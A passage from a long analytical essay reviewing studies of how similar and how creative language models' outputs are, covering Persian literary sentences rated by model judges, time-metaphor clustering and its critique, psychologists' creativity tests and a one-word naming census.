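DeepSeek-R1 was also the model that repeated whole sentences. One that begins "Love is the silent song of two hearts" appeared three times, and the researchers replaced the repeats with other sentences by the same model to preserve diversity. This is defensible for rating quality, but it removes direct evidence of sameness. The sentence has 20 words in English. If it made up three of 20 answers about love, the model would have needed to give each word a probability of about 91% on average, since 0.91²⁰ is about 0.15. With 100 answers about love, the figure would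 be 84%. A model with many equally good images to choose from would average far below both figures. The calculation is rough, because it relies on a translation and ignores the reasoning before the sentence.

The repetition would barely change an average similarity score. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, and three identical sentences account for only three of them. If the other pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the repeats would raise the average by less than 0.005. A study of sameness should therefore report exact repeats separately.

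### Figures of speech

Two people labelled the similes, metaphors, antitheses and hyperboles in each text. They agreed on 80% of the labels for human texts and 84% for model texts. The researchers had hoped to use models for the labelling too, but Claude and GPT-4o kept confusing similes with metaphors.

GPT-4.1 used the most figures of speech, with a simile in all 100 of its texts. People used a more even mix, mainly metaphors and similes. DeepSeek-R1 also relied heavily on those two but made more balanced use of antithesis and hyperbole, while Qwen2.5 used figures of speech more selectively. The researchers favoured human texts with at least one rhetorical device, so their sample probably has more such devices than Persian web writing in general. The gap between GPT-4.1 and ordinary writers may be larger than the study suggests.

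A writer can use a simile in every sentence and still make a different comparison each time. Tourajmehr and colleagues think GPT-4.1's overreliance on similes may partly explain its lower originality score. That seems doubtful if Claude scored each sentence separately, because the scores could not then have reflected how often similes recurred. On one of the originality questions, a simile even raises a sentence's score. Familiar comparisons are a more likely explanation.

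### Whether the prompt produces spontaneous writing

The researchers defend their prompt in a few lines. Spelled out, the argument for comparing the two sets of texts has three premises:

1. When native speakers write a literary sentence intuitively, it is concise, keeps to a topic and is rich in style.
2. A request for one literary sentence on a topic, with no examples, puts a model in the same position as those speakers.
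3. The CPers texts show what people write in that position.

If all three hold, people and models were doing the same task.

The description of intuitive writing has no independent support. The researchers looked for short texts and favored those with rhetorical devices, so the collection was bound to be concise and stylistically rich. Someone writing about despair on impulse might just as well produce a plain sentence or three rambling ones, which the selection would tend to exclude.

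The human texts are also doubtful examples of spontaneous writing. Several samples in the paper look like messages to send to someone else. One advises, "Never keep your heart line busy, maybe longing is calling", and another, for the Persian New Year, ends with a greeting. Literary text messages are an established genre in Persian. *Explanation and Analysing of SMS in Lyrical and Didactic Genres* covers 16,327 of them from 2007 to 2012. Websites and journals supply short messages for the public to use, according to *an investigation of SMS structure in Persian, the undertaken research*. Someone who forwards such a message has only chosen it. The original writer may have written it on impulse, but a website then had reason to keep the messages that many people would want to send. This selection could make the human texts more polished and more conventional than spontaneous writing.

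The paper also presents the same sentence, "Father means paving the roads of life with courage", first as a human text about fathers and later as GPT-4.1's sentence about despair. This is most likely a mistake in preparing the examples, because the sentence has nothing to do with despair, and fathers are a topic in CPers but not one of the five themes in the prompts. GPT-4.1 might have memorized the sentence from the web, but it would still have had to produce it in response to the wrong topic. The example should not count as evidence about GPT-4.1, but it casts doubt on the scores only if the same mix-up affected the data.

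Nobody gave the prompt to people for comparison. The word "literary" may explain some of the nights and stars, and Persian speakers given the same instruction might use them too. The researchers tried only one form of the prompt, so they could not separate a model's habits from its response to that word (other experiments, described later, do vary the wording). DeepSeek-R1 reasons before writing its sentences, so they are not first thoughts.

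The prompt is still a sensible way to see what a model writes by default. To learn whether that resembles spontaneous human writing, researchers could give the same five requests to 20 native speakers, with a minute for each. That would produce 100 human sentences, 20 on each theme, and allow a much fairer comparison of word counts.

### Five new raters and seven model judges

In August 2026, three of the original researchers and a colleague published a follow-up in *CLIN* on the reliability of the ratings (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026). Five graduate students, all native speakers of Persian, rated the 100 human texts and the 100 sentences by GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 3. Each student took about two hours, or about 36 seconds per text.

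They rated originality, fluency, elaboration, emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity. The researchers dropped flexibility because earlier studies found it too closely related to fluency. They also returned to Torrance's definition of fluency, the number of different ideas, so a fluency score in the follow-up measures something different from GPT-4.1's 4.99.

The five students agreed much less than the two raters in 2025. For originality, the reliability of their average score was 0.395. A standard formula estimates the reliability of one rater from the reliability R of the average of k raters:

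r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.395 and k = 5, r is about 0.12. The 2025 figures were 0.67 and 0.70, which imply about 0.5 for one rater even if they describe the average of two. The different scales may explain some of this gap, and so may the raters. In 2025, the researchers scored the texts themselves, using questions they had written, after meeting to align their judgments. The students also had a calibration session, but it evidently did not bring them as close together. The strong agreement in 2025 probably reflects how two people learned to apply a set of questions more than how Persian readers in general would judge the texts.

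Seven models then answered the same questionnaire as the students: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Modarres and colleagues compared the models' scores with the students' averages using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the texts in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The middle columns of the table show the average for the seven models.

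| Dimension | Correlation on human texts | Correlation on GPT-3.5 texts | Reliability of the students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The models did poorly on emotion and attractiveness. Noise in the students' ratings limits how well any judge can match them, but it does not explain why the models did so much worse on attractiveness than on originality, because the students' ratings were about equally reliable for both. A judge that perfectly tracked what the students had in common could expect a correlation of about √0.4, or 0.63, on either quality. The models averaged 0.40 for originality and only 0.07 for attractiveness, so they are missing something about attractiveness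 that the students shared.

More elaborate procedures did not help consistently. The researchers gave the judges sample ratings, took majority votes among three models, and had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude read one another's scores and revise their own. For attractiveness, none of these produced a statistically significant correlation with the students' ratings. Asking a model to choose the better of two texts was less reliable overall than asking for scores.

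Claude's scores also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. When the researchers paraphrased the questions but kept the same texts and criteria, Claude's new scores correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration, and the order of the texts changed substantially.

### What the ratings imply for the 2025 scores

Claude was still the best of the seven judges across originality, fluency and elaboration together, so choosing it was reasonable. The precision of the scores is harder to defend. The wide fluency gap between Qwen2.5 (2.51) and GPT-4.1 (4.99) probably reflects a real difference in how natural their sentences sound, but models only a few tenths of a point apart could change order if someone rephrased the questions.

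DeepSeek-R1's first place is also uncertain because the overall score weights the four dimensions equally, and the model was strongest in elaboration and flexibility. In the follow-up, the students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.58 with originality but only 0.25 with elaboration, so they might well have preferred a model with less detail and more original ideas. In addition, one of the three elaboration questions in 2025 was whether the sentence conveyed a specific feeling well, which is close to the emotion dimension on which model judges later did badly.

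Model judges may also give nearly perfect scores routinely. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models. A model judge gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for fluency, originality and creativity. Human readers gave the same stories 3.63 for fluency and 3.27 for creativity, close to their scores for the human stories. The judge was a different model and the texts were longer, so the result does not show that Claude overrated the Persian sentences. But a score of 4.99 from a model is weak evidence that readers would find almost nothing wrong.

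Model judges can do better on more limited tasks. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a model rated short ideas for using everyday objects. Its ratings had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 between two people. The usefulness of such an idea is presumably easier to judge than the beauty of a literary sentence.

### Measuring the sentences without a judge

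Modarres and colleagues also tried to replace the judge with three calculations. The name CLIN stands for Creativity as Lexical Ideas, Novelty, and N-grams. For originality, the calculation begins with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text of N tokens is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

P is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 41 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely tokens. The researchers limit perplexity to the range from 1 to 1,000 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They then multiply it by the text's cosine distance from the centre of all the texts on its topic:

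novelty = (PPL − 1)/999 × distance from the topic's centre

As an invented example, a text with a perplexity of 41 and a distance of 0.3 would score 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012. A machine-written text about melodies of longing has the same published score, and the students rated it 1.8 for originality. A plainer text about lost love scored 0.008, and the students rated it 1.2.

To score fluency, a program groups words with similar embeddings and counts the groups, on the assumption that each group represents an idea. It leaves out words that have no near neighbours. This could be a serious flaw for literary writing, because the most surprising image in a sentence may come from a word that resembles none of the others. To score elaboration, the program counts the different content words, so "Hope is a kettle filled for two" scores 4 and "Hope is a light in the dark" scores 3.

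Across the 200 texts, these measures had rank correlations with the students' ratings of 0.45 for originality, 0.46 for fluency and 0.67 for elaboration. The researchers also compared the measures with Claude on the human texts. The word count predicted elaboration significantly better than Claude did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.44 for the difference in correlation. The differences for originality and fluency were not significant. Longer texts have more room for detail, which may explain much of the word count's success.

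The novelty measure may not work for longer texts. In the stories Tutone and colleagues studied, perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost all human ratings, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. Perplexity is also high for nonsense, and Qwen2.5's constant oranges would probably score well on it. Modarres and colleagues designed a safeguard that compares a text's perplexity with that of versions with missing or shuffled words. Perplexity rises sharply when the words of a coherent text are out of order, but changes little for nonsense. Average quality scores fell from 0.85 to 0.61 as the researchers shuffled up to half of the words. They did not apply the safeguard in the main analysis because they considered the 200 texts well formed.

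The distance in the novelty formula could also measure how varied a collection is, which the 2025 ratings could not do. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine between the texts and their centre equals the square root of the average cosine over all pairs, including each text paired with itself. Researchers could find one centre for the human texts on hope and another for GPT-3.5's, then compare the texts' average distances from their own centres. With equal numbers of texts on each side, a smaller average distance for GPT-3.5 would suggest that its sentences were more alike.

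## Metaphors for time from dozens of models

The Persian study counted words in about 20 sentences on hope per model, so it is unclear how many sentences compared hope to a light. A larger experiment makes it possible to count such comparisons for time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

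In a reanalysis published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found even more river metaphors than the word "cluster" suggests, and very few weaver metaphors. They also argued that the original paper had compared its similarity scores with the wrong baseline.

### Queries from real conversations

To collect requests that people had actually typed, Jiang and colleagues started from WildChat, the public log of chatbot conversations. They kept harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426. They then used GPT-4o to remove gibberish, greetings and questions about the chatbot itself, clarify unclear wording, and separate queries with one best answer from those with many. The resulting collection, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries. About 58% of them ask for creative content, such as a short poem about watching a sunset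 or a joke about electric vehicles.

To check GPT-4o's sorting, the researchers recruited 86 people and had three of them judge each of 100 queries. By majority vote, the judges rated 89% of the queries open-ended. When asked how many reasonable answers a query had, they chose "more than 20" in 35% of cases and "fewer than 3" in 19%.

The second figure explains little of the similarity the researchers found, although fifty answers to a question with two good answers are bound to repeat. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.837 for the narrower queries and 0.800 for those that at least one judge thought had more than 20 answers.

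### Fifty answers to each query

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of the queries and tested more than 70 models, presenting the results for 25 of them in the body of the paper. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers then used an OpenAI embedding model to compute the cosine similarity between answers.

The 50 answers by one model to one query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers by different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models wrote the same motto, character for character, for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help.

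The exact wording of the queries had little effect on how similar the answers were. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 queries. Answers to a query and to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for answers to the same wording.

The identical mottos are striking but hard to interpret, because we don't know how often two people would write the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people would also give identical answers if asked to complete "as busy as a". A motto allows more variety than that, but it is short, and the request supplied three of its themes.

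### Rivers, thieves and weavers

Schaeffer and colleagues used two collections of metaphors. For the first, they asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The second came from Jiang and colleagues, who shared answers to the original prompt from 43 models with downloadable weights. No model is in both collections.

The claim that there were two clusters was based on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. For the 43 original models, such a plot captures only 18–19% of the variation. In the critics' plot of the newer answers, those about time formed about six visible groups.

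They also ran three clustering programs on the embeddings in more dimensions. The programs found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original answers. These counts differ too much to be good estimates of how many metaphors there were. With coarser settings, two of the programs did find exactly two clusters.

The better evidence comes from labels for everything that each answer compared time to. Claude Fable 5 assigned the labels, using 15 answers that the critics had labelled by hand as worked examples. A single answer could have several labels.

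| | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River, among answers with one comparison | 85.1% | 92.0% |

To test the labels, a second instance of the same model labelled 100 random answers from each collection without seeing the existing labels. Its main label was among the original ones for all 100 of the newer answers and 96 of the older ones. Two instances of one model may make the same mistakes, but recognizing that a sentence compares time to a river is fairly easy.

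The labels support half of the original description. One metaphor is overwhelmingly common. The rest are varied and less common, and weaving does not stand out among them and appears less often than theft in the original answers.

The 43 models that Schaeffer and colleagues received are not the 25 in the famous plot, which may have included more models that often use the weaver metaphor, as the newer commercial ones seem to. But the 43 models come from the same study and answered the same prompt, so a second major cluster should have appeared among their responses at a higher rate than 3.3%.

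### One metaphor or six

The effective number of comparisons in the newer collection is 6.23, which seems high given how common rivers are in it. The number is this high because 132 of the 750 answers offer several metaphors to choose from, often for different moods. These answers make up 18% of the collection but contain half of all the comparisons. Three Gemini models wrote 125 of these 132 answers, and the five OpenAI models wrote none.

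For the 617 answers that use a single metaphor, the effective number falls to 1.86. Two of these answers picked at random would make the same comparison about 73% of the time. The figure for the original collection is similarly inflated. Its comparisons taken together have an effective number of 7.11, but this drops to 2.05 without one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which answered with long brainstorming lists.

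Which number is more useful depends on what the reader wants. Someone who asks for a metaphor and receives five can choose among them, although 60% of the answers with several metaphors also include the river. But 6.23 is a misleading estimate of how varied one-metaphor answers are, and most of the models gave only one metaphor.

A count of images doesn't show how much answers with the same image differ, or how often answers repeat exactly. The labels also record what each answer claims about time, for instance that nobody can keep a moment. The newer models used the river to make 49 distinct claims, with an effective number of about 15. The collection also has 18 groups of answers that are identical character for character.

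### Time and other topics

Time is an unusually favourable topic for showing sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked the 15 newer models for metaphors about 11 other topics they had fixed in advance. Within single models, answers about time were the most alike of all twelve topics, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.854, while answers about food were the most varied, at 0.741.

Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 answers on each topic by their main idea, in two separate samples. The next table gives the results for seven topics, with the mean cosine across all 750 answers for comparison.

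| Topic | Mean cosine | Share of most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.72 | 71.5% | 1.6 |
| Time | 0.70 | 68.0% | 1.6 |
| The Internet | 0.72 | 62.5% | 2.4 |
| Love | 0.62 | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| Food | 0.57 | 24.0% | 4.3 |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24.0% | 4.4 |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23.0% | 4.9 |

The effective numbers leave out ideas with fewer than ten answers, so they probably understate the variety on every topic. The differences between topics are still large. For half of the twelve topics, the most common idea accounts for less than 30% of the answers, so the claim that models always write the same metaphor is nearly true for time and change but false for hope and nature.

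The table is also a good test of cosine similarity. Time and hope differ by only 0.02 on that measure, but hope has almost three times as many effective ideas as time. Love looks more varied than hope by cosine but has fewer effective ideas. If the labels are roughly right, comparing topics by cosine alone would put some of them in the wrong order.

### The same-prompt floor

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar we would expect answers to be when they are not especially alike. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different queries. A pair might be an introduction to an invented religion and a hundred words on what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison, the median similarity was about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

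They object that any sensible writer's answers would exceed this baseline, because two answers to one question share at least a subject and a language. A fairer baseline, the same-prompt floor, is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time.

To estimate it, the critics used the answers of the 43 original models and separated them by idea in two ways:

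1. **By embedding.** A program sorted the answers to each of 50 queries into clusters. Pairs from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.723.
2. **By label.** Claude Fable 5 assigned a core idea to each of 100 answers to each of 15 queries. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.

The first method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to define different ideas and to compare them. The second method avoids this and gives nearly the same answer, so the floor of about 0.7 does not depend on the clustering.

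The original paper also counted how many pairs exceeded certain thresholds, which allows a direct comparison.

| Pairs of answers to one prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by label | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the original experiment | 81% | 61.2% |

A pair above 0.8 may therefore contain two quite different ideas. But the original pairs pass that threshold two to three times as often (61.2/32 = 1.9 and 61.2/20 = 3.1). The critics acknowledge that this excess remains in their own test. The figures in the last row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the ordinary answers would exceed the thresholds at least as often.

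Neither side discusses a weakness in the comparison. Davey and colleagues describe the original pairs as coming from the same model, whereas the critics drew theirs from a pool of 43 models. Some of the excess may therefore come from similar length and phrasing in each model's responses, rather than from repeated ideas.

The floor could also be too high for judging human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on answers by models, and if all chatbots write in a similar style, their river and thief metaphors will be more similar than a river metaphor by one person and a thief metaphor by another. The critics checked for an effect of style by comparing answers to different prompts, and found that pairs by the same model were hardly more similar than pairs by different models (0.111 and 0.109). This rules out a large effect of each model's own style across topics, but not a style that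 all the models share or one that appears only when they write about the same thing.

No single threshold suits every prompt, either. With the embedding method, the floor ranged from 0.26 for one query to 0.90 for another. It was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 queries, so a similarity of 0.8 is not evidence of convergence for those 11. Even within a single query, cosine similarity predicts shared ideas only modestly. A pair with the same idea had a higher cosine than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

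### Readers' judgments of similarity

The critics had called for human judgments of similarity on this kind of material, and a small set appeared two months later in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). People rated 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat answers, with three raters per pair. Their ratings of similarity in meaning had a rank correlation of 0.417 with embedding similarity and 0.606 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. For one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.852, the raters gave 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

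Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 queries. They wanted to know whether two models differ from each other more than one model differs from itself, so they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

The three Ds are the average distances between answers from any models to any queries, from different models to the same query, and from one model to the same query. If N is 1, switching models adds no variety. With embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.905. With BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, N was only 0.341. The researchers concluded that models "say similar things in different words".

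The value for embeddings is high partly because D_random again comes mostly from unrelated answers, the undemanding baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. If the reference distance were 0.29, roughly what they found for different ideas under one prompt, N would fall to 0.60. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models. Two models' answers would still overlap considerably, but using a second model would add some variety.

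The trend over time is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. On most measures that changed significantly, each model's answers became more alike, while answers from different models became less alike. But embedding similarity between models rose, so a study that used only embeddings would have missed this divergence. The 15 newer models in the critics' collection had an average within-model cosine similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models.

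Jiang and colleagues also measured overlap between models in another way, by counting how many models wrote the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each query. The average was about eight. It would be one if no two models wrote alike, and about 22 of the 25 if the models were interchangeable, because 50 answers drawn at random would miss any one model with a probability of roughly (24/25)⁵⁰, or 0.13. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the overlap is less alarming than it seems from the average alone. The count for 25 varied human writers is unknown.

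### Whether the remedy must come in training

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase variety without retraining the models by raising the temperature to 2 and using min-p sampling, which excludes words far less likely than the most likely one. Since 61.2% of pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8, they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

Schaeffer and colleagues rightly reject this inference. The failure of one sampling method does not show that others would fail, and the original paper tested no change to training that might have worked better. The critics had also reanalysed the human ratings that the developers of min-p collected, and found no sign that the method increases diversity. Rewording the prompt did spread the embeddings out, as a later section explains.

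Models already produce metaphors other than rivers and weavers in response to the plain request, including thieves, sculptors, glaciers and candles, but they rarely do so. If they could produce only rivers and weavers, they would need retraining before they offered anything else.

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a revision of *Artificial Hivemind*. The first version described "just two primary clusters" of time metaphors. In the revision, they call the weaver "a secondary one" and are more cautious about whether the solution has to come in training. They acknowledge that dividing the metaphors into rivers and weavers may be too simple, that embeddings may miss some creative variation, and that the study does not establish what causes the sameness.

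The revision does not cite the critique, so it is unclear whether the changes respond to it. The researchers do not appear to have published a separate reply. Even "secondary" seems too strong a word for the weaver metaphor in the answers they shared from 43 models, since more of those answers call time a thief than a weaver.

### The missing human answers

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither side has a set of human answers to the same prompt. Heraclitus compared the world to a river about 2,500 years ago, and in 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson wrote that metaphors of time as motion are built into everyday speech. A model that writes about rivers in 85% of its answers may have lost most of the variety in human writing, or it may have learned what people usually write. Either would produce the same concentration of rivers, so we can't tell which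 happened without human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid participants online. They suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions, and dropped the pilot without reporting results. They give no exact share, but the suspicion is plausible because a chatbot can write a metaphor in a few seconds and participants are paid whether or not they write their own.

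Contamination of this kind would tend to hide the difference the researchers are looking for. Suppose people chose the river a hypothetical 30% of the time and chatbots chose it 85% of the time. If chatbots wrote half of the "human" answers, the river's share of that sample would be about 58%, and the measured gap would be half the real one.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) includes evidence from an ordinary survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Machine-written answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. They were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, and mentioned more themes, with a median of four against one. So individual answers in a contaminated sample could look more thoughtful than those in a genuine one, even if the sample as a whole was less varied in meaning.

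The nearest substitute for a matched human collection is Davey and colleagues' comparison of 23 models with volunteers on 390 prompts in 13 languages. For 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than two people's. The other eight pairs involved very small models that often wrote incoherently. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

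The average similarity between two people was 0.657, below the critics' floor of about 0.7 for models with different ideas. Both studies used the same embedding model, so the gap is a hint that the floor includes some sameness of style that people do not share. The comparison is loose, though, because the prompts and languages differ, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. The volunteers were also writing training material for chatbots, and few of the prompts would have called for anything like a metaphor.

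A small experiment could settle the question about rivers. A hundred people, given the same prompt as the models, could each write one metaphor by hand or in a supervised room. If half of them chose the river, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish 50% from 85%.

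## Standard creativity tests given to people and models

The metaphor studies had no human answers to the same prompt. Such answers are easier to collect with psychologists' creativity tests, which require only words and short phrases. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave three of these tests to 22 language models and 102 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

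The alternative uses test names an object and asks for up to ten uses for it. *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, an account of the study by Wenger's university, Duke, gives the example of a book used as a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling. The forward flow test starts with one word and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the word that follows from that one, for about 20 words. Duke's example goes from fire to candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee, stripes and zebra. The divergent association task asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. One sample answer in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) begins with ocean, mathematics, hammer and justice.

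Answers like these suit the question better than stories would, because a story's style affects its embedding and a list of ten nouns has almost no style. Wenger and Kenett wanted to compare what the answers said, not how they were structured, and two of the three tests fix the structure in advance.

### Originality and variability

Each test has its own originality score, which is calculated for one answer at a time from distances between embeddings (one minus the cosine similarity). For alternative uses, the score is the distance between the object and the words of the proposed use, with unusual words such as "doorstop" weighted more heavily than words such as "it". For word chains, it is the average distance of each word from all the words before it. For unrelated words, it is the average distance between the words in the list.

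To measure variability, Wenger and Kenett turned each participant's whole answer into one embedding and calculated the distance between every two participants. They used only seven of the models here, each from a different developer: AI21, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Every pair consisted of two different models or two different people, so the result does not depend on asking one model the same thing repeatedly. The preprint of January 2025 gives these averages:

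| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two tests and lower on the third. On all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's answers were. The differences in variability were between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The models' answers also had far more words in common than people's did, which explains at least part of the similarity.

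The significance tests are less informative than they look because they assume independent pairs. Seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model is in six of them. For alternative uses, the p-value is about 10⁻⁸⁰, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the pairs were independent and models and people were equally varied. The gap is large on three different tests, which is better evidence than any of the p-values.

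### Other explanations for the gap

The models' first answers to the alternative uses test were wordier than people's, which could have made them look more alike. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban cite earlier work suggesting that automatic scores of originality and variability may reflect a model's style rather than its ideas. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' answers were closer in length to people's, and the table above uses those answers. When they then kept only one-word uses, variability rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

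This check supports the finding, but the gap fell by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from phrasing, though how much is unclear because discarding the longer uses also discards the ideas in them. Phrasing can't explain the gap for the word chains, which is the largest of the three, because the chains consist of single words.

The instructions also differed slightly. People had to list "creative uses" for an object, while the models' prompt left out the word "creative". Wenger and Kenett did test the effect of asking models for creativity in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. The strongest version, which called for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score, raised the models' variability on alternative uses from 0.459 to 0.576.

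Wenger and Kenett describe this as a slight improvement, but it closes 42% of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and soulless raised variability, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the prompt in any way. Raising the temperature worked less well. It made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish, according to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the published study.

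Choosing models from different companies hardly increased variability. On a longer list of objects, five of Meta's Llama models had an average variability of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. Dolan reports that models from the same company were more alike, but in the preprint this difference in averages is far from significant.

Finally, because some of the people might have used a chatbot, Wenger and Kenett compared the people's answers with those from earlier studies, done before chatbots were in common use. The new answers varied slightly more than the old ones on the word chain and unrelated words tests, but less on the alternative uses test. Chatbot use would probably have narrowed the gap between people and models rather than caused it.

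### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wenger's group, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the alternative uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. On everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

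The trend went in the same direction whichever model represented each company, but the earliest periods contain few models. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the researchers embedded its whole list of uses together. If newer models format their lists more alike, the formatting could account for part of the decline.

A test with one-word answers avoids this problem. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. By October it covered 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight separate runs of each prompt and no system prompt. Parikh counted matching words, so the results do not depend on an embedding model or a judge.

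"Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word had 58%. The least concentrated category was virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Models were not simply choosing the most frequent words in English. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 different words they picked, and the favourite answer was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. The one-word limit does not explain the agreement either, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh removed the limit. Even the less common answers were alike, as 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

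Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the others. For an answer a,

surprisal = −log₂((number of other models' answers equal to a + 1) / (number of other models' answers + V))

where V is the number of different words given in that category. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for a word that no other model used. For trees, "oak" scores about 0.07 bits and a tree that no other model named scores nearly 10. The averages across all categories ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4.

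These scores show no general trend toward sameness. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini models became more conventional. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, well above several earlier Claude models. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, the overall correlation with release order was weak and not significant. Agreement is still high among the models of late 2026, but it is unclear whether it is still increasing.

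### The census and human answers

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published lists of what people name first. The most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. For fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but models named it in only three of 828 answers.

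This comparison counts eight answers from each model but only one from each person. Parikh therefore also gave every model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. For 92% of the models' votes, at least one person had given the same answer, so the models rarely chose anything odd.

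The human data come from American undergraduates in about 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give just one. The students' shared background shows in one of the two exceptions, the question asking for a country. The United States was named by 66% of the students but appeared only twice in the models' 820 answers. The overall gap would probably have been larger with a more varied group of people.

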